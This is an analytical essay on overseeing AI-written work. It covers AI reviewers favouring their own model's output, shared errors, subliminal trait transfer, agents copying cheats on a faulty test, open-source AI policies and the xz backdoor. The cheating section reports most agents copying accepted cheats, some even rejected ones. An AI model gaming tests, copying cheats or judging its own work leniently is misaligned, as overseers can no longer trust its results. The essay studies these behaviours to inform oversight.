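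At Anthropic, an AI reviewer now reads every proposed code change. The company tested it on past code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had got past the existing checks, so this is a real gain. But Anthropic attributes the old code to its engineers, so the result doesn't establish how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

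### AI reviewers that favour their own model's work

An AI reviewer may rate work by the same model more highly, a tendency called self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and compare their own summaries with those by people and other models. All three favoured their own, and GPT-4 could pick out its own 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own writing, self-preference rose and fell with that ability.

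A model that prefers its own answer isn't necessarily biased, since the answer may be better. Later researchers therefore looked only at questions the model had got wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't enough, because a model that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and will sometimes choose its own bad answer by chance.

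They therefore repeated the experiments from four earlier papers with an extra control, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% of being the better choice, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave to others' wrong answers. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant with this control, so much of the apparent favouritism, though not all of it, was confusion.

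Newer models still show the effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven gave the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

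All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed the average, and showing the models' names reduced it by only about 8%. Hiding who wrote the work can prevent a label penalty, but it does almost nothing to reduce self-preference.

Confusion alone can't explain this result. A judge that ranked answers partly at random would move its own weak answers up but its own strong answers down. Claude Opus 5 wrote the strongest answers, which the other judges gave an average rank of about 2.0. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked them first, for an average of about 1.04.

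The judges may simply have shared their own model's standards for a good answer, such as how long or cautious it should be. An overseer faces the same problem either way, because the reviewer and the producer have the same standards. Nobody knows yet whose ranking is closer to the truth, because doctors had not finished checking the answers when Ansari and colleagues published their results.

Self-preference matters most when an AI reviewer compares its own model's work with work by people or other models. If every submission comes from the same model and the reviewer overrates each by about the same amount, the same ones will still rank highest. But overrating can still let bad work reach a fixed pass mark, so a company whose model reviews its own code should use an independent check to set that mark.

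### Mistakes that producer and reviewer share

A reviewer with no self-preference could still miss the producer's mistakes. If a model wrongly treats a library function as returning times in seconds, it will write code on that basis, and a second copy of the model reviewing the code will find nothing wrong.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models were especially likely to choose the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The faults that remain in a good model's work may therefore be the ones that another good model is most likely to miss.

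An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's code contains 30 defects, 15 from slips and 15 from false beliefs. A reviewer using the same model catches 80% of the slips but only 10% of the false beliefs. An unrelated reviewer catches 60% of each. All reviews are otherwise independent.

| Reviewers | Slips found | False beliefs found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
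| One, same model | 12.0 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Two, same model | 14.4 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| One of each | 13.8 | 9.6 | 23.4 |

The second row is probably too favorable, because repeated runs of one model tend to find the same things, as they did in Litvak's test.

Choosing a reviewer from another company helps less than the example suggests if that company's models make the same factual errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A test, a proof checker or a person who knows the system is likely to make errors that overlap less with an AI's.

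Review by the same model can sometimes be useful. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review helped OpenAI's Codex but not Claude, probably because Claude had already caught most of what a second reading could find, while Codex had more left to correct. To check whether self-review works for a particular model, an overseer can collect real faults from that model's work and measure how many each candidate reviewer catches.

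### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the work itself can fail completely when its purpose is to train another model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

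1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They take a fresh copy of the same original model, the student, and train it on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
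5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than it would have without this training. A preference for owls is harmless, but teachers trained to behave badly in a broad range of situations passed that on too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

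Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary English. Their teachers paraphrased sentences on other subjects, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gap was 18 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. Not every preference transferred, and the result for owls was too weak to distinguish from chance.

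*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an instruction to love owls shifts the numbers representing the teacher's internal processing, all in roughly the same direction. This slightly changes which random digits the teacher produces. A student that learns to imitate those digits acquires a similar shift, and that direction also represents a love of owls in the student. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it generated data, the effect almost disappeared.

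This explains why the student usually has to come from the same base model. Another model represents owls by a different internal direction, so the pattern in the digits isn't linked to owls in that model. Blank and colleagues found, for example, that shifting the model OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with that trait. Gisler and colleagues cite a case of transfer between different base models, but the text in that case still contained hints of the trait.

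The effect also fails under several other conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Training changes all of the student's weights | Nief and colleagues found no transfer; it appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on |
| The add-on is too small or too large | Transfer weakens or disappears, and the best size differs between animals |
| The test uses a different standing instruction from training | In one case the student named wolves in 50% of answers with the same instruction and 13% with none |
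| The instruction doesn't produce a clear internal shift | Blank and colleagues found no transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs |
| The researchers use the simplest training algorithm | Blank and colleagues found that a few large, unrelated changes drown out the signal |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of one training method. This is reassuring for the small open models they tested, but less so for commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

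For anyone who trains models on AI-written data, this is the clearest case where knowing the origin reveals a problem that inspection misses. Two lists of random numbers can look equally harmless even though only one came from a teacher model with a bad trait. The contents would make the origin irrelevant only for a reader who could detect the pattern that carries the trait, and no human can. Even that reader would need to know which model will train on the list, because the same list may affect one model and not another.

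Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model directly. If a developer later finds a fault in a teacher, it can then trace every dataset the teacher produced and every student trained on them. Testing only the students for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Better inspection may eventually help, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the student's performance.

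None of this gives a software maintainer a reason to distrust an AI-written patch. Running the patch doesn't train anything, and its behaviour depends only on the code.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour without training, by reading what other agents did. In most of Vaid's experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' code before submitting their own. Each entry usually had a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

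Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents all used one OpenAI model, but the other OpenAI models in the study also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In one experiment, agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared file, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them there still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because acceptance signals that the group permits cheating and because the code demonstrates a method that works. Rejecting a cheat removes the signal of permission, but other agents can still see the method in the file.

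A bad submission can lower the quality of later submissions if other agents can still read it after the overseer rejects it. This is a problem for a merit rule, which treats a bad submission as dealt with once it has been rejected. The record of what an agent read therefore has to include rejected work.

Such a record also helps an overseer decide what to check after discovering a cheat. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Suppose 40 of 256 agents had read a cheating neighbour's code and these rates apply. About 18 of those 40 and about 4 of the other 216 would have cheated. By checking the 40 first, the overseer would find roughly four fifths of the cheats with about a sixth of the work.

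The record should identify the conversation as well as the model, because two pieces of work by the same model on the same day can deserve different amounts of suspicion. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty shared file. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32% respectively, so most of the influence had gone.

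The experiments put agents under unusual pressure because every correct solution failed a test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often cheating starts and spreads in working teams is unknown. A record of who read what also becomes less useful when everyone reads the same things. In Vaid's small teams, every agent could open the one shared file, so a list of the file's readers might have included the whole team.

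## Choosing a rule by the failures it catches and misses

None of the five rules prevents every failure, so the choice depends on which failures are likely and which would do the most harm. In the next table, we assume that reviewers read all the work a rule doesn't ban, and that the overseer learns about some but not all AI use.

| Failure | Origin ban | Merit rule | Disclosure rule | Scrutiny rule | Accountability rule |
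|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible defects | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Plausible hidden defects | Partly caught | Missed | Missed | Partly caught | Partly caught |
| A flood of weak work | Partly caught | Missed | Missed | Made worse | Partly caught |
| The same error in many submissions | Partly caught | Missed | Partly caught | Partly caught | Missed |
| Harm planted on purpose | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
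| No one answerable afterwards | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Mostly caught |
| Good work turned away | Caused | Avoided | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| False accusation | Caused | Avoided | Possible | Minor | Minor |

Ordinary review finds visible defects whoever wrote them, so the rules differ only on hidden ones. A ban keeps out the hidden defects in any AI work it catches, but not those in human work. Closer checks find more hidden defects if they test something ordinary review doesn't. People who have to answer for their submissions will find some too, although Levin tested his kernel patch and still missed the dropped marker.

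A flood of weak work is harmful because it uses up reviewers' time. Robles and German (2026) explain in *You can contribute if you* that the effort of writing a patch used to filter out many attempts before they were submitted, and that even a weak submission could deserve attention because its author might become a regular contributor. AI weakens the filter. A ban and an accountability rule each partly replace it. Under a ban, maintainers can close what they recognise as AI work without judging its quality. An accountability rule makes contributors check their work before submitting it.

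A scrutiny rule makes the flood worse because each AI submission then takes longer to review. Giving the extra check to an AI reviewer may not help much. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers who adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer then reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of the developers surveyed said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

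When a model repeats an error in many submissions, the overseer needs to know which submissions the model wrote. A merit rule doesn't require anyone to report this. Under an accountability rule, twenty people may each take responsibility for the same model's mistake without knowing about the others. Disclosure helps most if the statement names the model, but few policies require this. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about what a disclosure must contain, of which 40 were for the name of the AI agent and only 9 for the model version. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring model names to avoid giving proprietary software companies free advertising.

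Some projects tell coding agents to leave AI out of the record. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found that 26% had written instructions for agents. Among instruction files with rules on commit messages, the notes stored with each recorded change, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. For pull-request descriptions, 1.9% forbid disclosure and 5.7% require it. An AI model sorted the instructions, so the exact figures are uncertain. A project that wants to trace a faulty model's work needs the AI credited in the commit message, because the message stays with the code.

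Any contributor can disappear after a merge, whether or not they used AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that more than 67.5% of pull requests co-written with AI came from people with no earlier ownership of the project's code, and that projects merged such work faster and with little feedback. Only an accountability rule requires someone to promise in advance to look after the code, and that person may still break the promise.

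A rule can itself cause the last two failures. A ban rejects good AI work by design, and the other rules can do so indirectly, for example when a label lowers a rating or when a newcomer can't explain a patch that happens to be correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an earlier study in which about 30% of surveyed contributors whose work was not accepted said the experience demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. A merit rule avoids this harm only while reviewers have time to read everything.

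False accusations do the most damage when the rule punishes people on suspicion. The Deno project, which makes a system for running JavaScript programs, promises not to penalize AI use but rejects pull requests that it suspects of undisclosed AI use. The project behind the terminal program Ghostty keeps a public list of people who send bad AI work and blocks their future contributions. Other projects may use the list too, so a wrong entry could harm someone well beyond Ghostty. The testing tool Vitest has a milder rule. Apparently automated submissions are labeled "maybe automated" and closed after three days unless a person responds, so an innocent contributor can correct the mistake with one reply.

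### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a development version of the Linux system Debian were using more processor time than they should. He traced the problem to xz, a file-compression tool present in most Linux systems. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine. The backdoor had the highest possible severity score, but Freund found it before the affected versions reached most systems in everyday use.

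The backdoor came from one of the project's own maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan. The campaign began in 2021 and took more than two years. Other accounts, apparently part of the same operation, pressured the original maintainer, who eventually made Jia Tan a maintainer. The attack depended on patience and misplaced trust in a person, and a ban on AI work addresses neither.

The other four rules would have done little better. A reviewer could have read every line of ordinary code in the public repository without finding the attack, because the malicious code was inside compressed files and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release files. A disclosure rule relies on honest answers, and a scrutiny rule based on AI use would have sent reviewers to other people's patches. Jia Tan even met the wording of an accountability rule, as a named person, though probably under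 a false name, who understood the code and had agreed to maintain it. Filters that admit people with a good track record would also have let Jia Tan through.

To guard against planted harm, a project has to consider what a change could do, whoever or whatever wrote it. It can require a second maintainer to approve anything that runs during the build, and it can build its releases automatically from the public code so that nobody can quietly add a file. These precautions may matter more if attackers use AI agents to build track records of helpful contributions in many projects at once.

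### One batch of 1,000 submissions

The rules that catch hidden defects have different drawbacks. Suppose an overseer receives 300 AI submissions, 30% of them defective, and 700 human submissions, 15% of them defective. Ordinary review catches 30% of the AI defects and 60% of the human defects, and rejects no sound work. All these figures are invented.

The batch contains 90 defective AI submissions and 105 defective human ones. Under a merit rule, reviewers miss 63 of the AI defects and 42 of the human ones, so they accept 105 defective submissions along with all 805 good ones.

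Now suppose the overseer can identify 60% of the AI work, or 180 submissions. A ban rejects all 180, of which 54 are defective and 126 are good. A scrutiny rule gives the same 180 a second, closer check, which raises the catch rate for their defects to 70%.

| Rule | Reviews needed | Defective work accepted | Good work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit rule | 1,000 | 105 | 805 |
| Origin ban | 820 | 67 | 679 |
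| Scrutiny rule | 1,180 | 83 | 805 |

Compared with the merit rule, the ban keeps out about 38 more defective submissions but loses 126 good ones. Leaving aside the reviews it saves, the ban is better only if accepting one defective submission does more harm than losing about 3.3 good ones. Compared with the scrutiny rule, the ban keeps out only about 16 more defective submissions, so that threshold rises to about 7.8. If the ban relies on a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human work, it would also reject 14 human submissions, about 12 of them good.

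A disclosure rule alone gives the same result as a merit rule, but an accountability rule can reduce the number of defects before review. Suppose that people who must answer for their AI work find and fix 40% of its defects, or 36 of the 90. If these are a random selection, reviewers then accept about 80 defective submissions and 841 good ones. That is fewer defective submissions and more good ones than under the scrutiny rule, with no extra reviews.

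But senders may mostly fix the defects that reviewers would have caught anyway. If the 36 they fix include all 27 that ordinary review would have caught, reviewers will catch none of the remaining 54 and will accept 96 defective submissions in total. The benefit therefore depends on whether senders know something that reviewers don't, such as what the AI had to guess.

### The input that matters most

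The break-even point for a ban follows from two quantities. Let d be the defective share of AI work and c the share of its defects that review would catch if the overseer didn't ban it. The ban pays if the cost of one accepted defect, measured in good submissions, is more than

(1 − d) ÷ [d × (1 − c)]

In a comparison with the scrutiny rule, c is the catch rate of the closer check. The next table halves or doubles one input at a time.

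| Input changed | Ban beats merit rule if a defect costs more than | Ban beats scrutiny rule if a defect costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 15% of AI work is defective | 8.1 | 18.9 |
| 60% of AI work is defective | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary review catches 15% of AI defects | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary review catches 60% of AI defects | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Closer check catches only 35% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
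| Overseer identifies only 30% of AI work | 3.3 | 7.8 |

The ranking of the rules depends most on how much AI work is defective. If 60% is defective, a ban beats a merit rule even when accepting a defective submission does slightly less harm than losing a good one. If 15% is defective, accepting a defective submission has to be about eight times as harmful as losing a good one for the ban to come out ahead. The quality of human work doesn't affect the comparison, since all of these rules treat human work the same way.

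The share of AI work that the overseer identifies doesn't affect the threshold either, because a ban that finds half as much AI work prevents half as many defects and loses half as many good submissions. This holds only if the identified work is typical of all the AI work. When the overseer relies on disclosure, the identified work may come from more careful users and be better than the rest. If only 20% of the 180 identified submissions are defective, then 45% of the 120 that escape the ban are defective, and the threshold against a merit rule rises from 3.3 to 5.7.

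Lack of review time can also reverse the ranking. The scrutiny rule needs 180 extra reviews to keep out about 22 defective submissions, or roughly 8 reviews for each. If a review takes half an hour, this is worthwhile when an accepted defect would later create more than about four hours of work. But if reviewers have time for only 1,000 reviews and choose submissions at random, the closer checks limit them to about 847 submissions, and they accept roughly 71 defective and 682 good ones. The ban gives almost the same results and leaves 180 reviews unused. An overseer with a full queue therefore needs a way to save time elsewhere before adopting a scrutiny rule.

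### Conditions that favour each rule

A merit rule is the natural choice for an overseer who certifies only a product, can read everything and has found that review works about equally well on AI and human work. It also suits proofs that a machine can check. Critics can object that it ignores useful evidence. In the batch above, 23% of the accepted AI work is defective, compared with 6.6% of the accepted human work, and the overseer does not act on the difference. Supporters can reply that the gap shows a need for better review, which would help with human work too. That is a good reply if the overseer can improve review soon, but otherwise ignoring a gap this large is hard to defend.

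Origin bans suit exams and training tasks where the overseer has no other way to test a person's skill, and projects whose maintainers doubt they have the right to use AI output. They can also make sense for quality reasons if most AI submissions are bad, defects would do serious damage and reviewers are overloaded. In a survey of 86 organisations, the analyst firm RedMonk found that complete bans cluster around low-level system software, where it considers reviewers' time scarcest. Defects in such software can also do serious damage, so either the shortage of reviewers' time or the risk of damage could explain the pattern.

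Many opponents of bans doubt that projects can enforce them. lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* covers the policy of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, and quotes a commenter who argued that "unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty". Another commenter replied that people who break such rules eventually slip up, because they have to keep answering questions about code they didn't write. A third, who maintains Linux reference pages, said that AI use by occasional contributors is easy to recognise in non-trivial work because, in his experience, AI makes basic mistakes two lines away from code that does the same thing perfectly.

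But he can't know how much AI work he failed to recognise. The argument about slipping up is stronger for long-standing contributors, who have a reputation to lose, than for strangers who send one patch and leave. A ban can probably work in a small project whose members know one another, but in a popular project that gets most of its patches from strangers, it will mainly exclude the people who admit to using AI.

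Disclosure rules are useful to an overseer who doesn't yet know how AI use affects quality. In *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026), rOpenSci, which reviews research software, presents its AI policy as part of what it is testing and admits that it cannot know how AI will eventually affect its reviews. *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating*, a post by the company Mozilla.ai, argues for asking contributors about AI use without treating it as a fault, so that reviewers know how to read the work.

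Such a rule is hard on honest people if disclosing AI use brings them trouble. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found explicit disclosure of AI use in 29.5% of them. These commits drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others. A supporter of disclosure can reply that it is meant to prompt questions, and that a project can protect contributors by forbidding reviewers to reject work merely because an AI helped. This seems fair as long as the questions concern the code.

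An incomplete record is a more serious limitation. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for declared AI use in 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages and found it in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. The increase could reflect more AI use, more openness or tools that add a declaration by default. An overseer who treated the other 95% of July 2026 commits as human work would probably be wrong about many of them.

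A scrutiny rule is the better choice when the overseer can identify most AI work, has time to spare and has a closer check that finds many more defects. Some reviewers already behave as though such a rule existed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code. The reviewers may have been stricter, or the code may have needed more correction.

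Critics of judging work by its origin can say that the content of a change is a better guide to risk. An AI's correction to a help page needs less checking than a person's rewrite of a login system. But an overseer can use both, setting the depth of review by what a change could break, then adding a check for AI work where ordinary review has missed AI defects. In the batch above, this would mean fewer than 180 extra reviews. The overseer should also check a random share of the undeclared work just as closely, so that people have less reason to hide AI use.

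Accountability rules suit projects that have to maintain what they accept, and workplaces where nearly all the work involves AI. They don't require anyone to know how much of the work an AI did. Their weakness is that people can put their name to work they have barely read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-written changes and 46% for other changes. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes without AI markers, so counting reviews alone would have missed most of this decline.

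Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments partly because the code is better or more repetitive. The figures also cover reviewers, not people who sign for their own work, though both are tempted to trust output that looks right. To check whether signers understand what they submit, a project can pick a few submissions at random and ask each sender why the change works, what else they tried and what would break if someone removed a particular line.

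### Testing a rule in force

There is still little evidence on what happens after projects adopt an AI policy. *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026) analysed 385 policies and their effects on projects. According to Hora and colleagues' summary, adoption brought more engagement from maintainers, more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* adds that adoption was associated with differences in code quality, but doesn't mention whether quality rose or fell.

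These results are encouraging, but they don't identify the best rule, so an overseer who wants to know whether a rule works will have to test it. Maintainers may write a policy just as they start paying closer attention to AI submissions, and that attention alone could lead to richer reviews. Many policies combine several rules, so it's hard to tell which one had the effect. Disclosure would also be expected to rise when a project starts asking for it. Hora and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether blocking users or restricting newcomers drives away legitimate contributors.

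To estimate how much good work a ban turns away, an overseer can have a random sample of the rejected work reviewed again. The overseer removes any mention of AI or of the earlier rejection, mixes the sample with accepted work and gives it all to reviewers who haven't seen it before.

The result needs correcting for the defects that reviewers miss. In the batch above, 30% of the banned submissions are defective, but ordinary review catches only 30% of those. In a sample of 100, reviewers would therefore reject 9, and the ban would seem to have turned away 91 good submissions when the true number is about 70. Planting known defects in the same sample gives an estimate of the catch rate. Dividing the 9% rejection rate by 0.30 then gives the correct defective share of 30%.

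That estimate is still rough. Even if the overseer knows the catch rate exactly, 9 rejections in 100 are consistent with a defective share of about 16% to 54%. The closer check, which catches 70% of defects, would reject 21 of the 100 and narrow the range to about 20% to 43%. It makes sense to use the best available reviewers for this test, because the sample is small and the result may affect hundreds of later submissions.

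Randomised trials can show what a rule changes. A project with a scrutiny rule could randomly give half of its declared AI submissions the closer check and the other half ordinary review, with planted defects in both. It would need about 24 planted defects in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 70%. Conferences can ask authors and reviewers which policies they accept, then randomly assign a policy only to papers whose authors accept either, as ICML did for some of its submissions. An outright ban is harder to randomise fairly, but an overseer could exempt a random tenth of the AI submissions and review them normally. The overseer should announce the exemption in advance so that submitters know declaring AI use doesn't mean certain rejection.

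Any overseer who penalises people for suspected AI use should also publish how many people they penalised, how many of those had a right to appeal, how many appealed and how many won, along with the kind of evidence behind each decision.

Every rule should expire on a set date unless the overseer renews it, because the quality of AI work can change within months. The overseer can decide in advance what result would justify renewal. Suppose a project considers one accepted defect as harmful as the loss of five good submissions, and its ordinary review catches 30% of AI defects. By the break-even formula, a ban is then better than a merit rule only while more than about 22% of AI submissions are defective. If the repeat reviews put the share clearly below 22%, the project should let the ban lapse. If the estimate is too uncertain to tell, the project can enlarge the sample before deciding.
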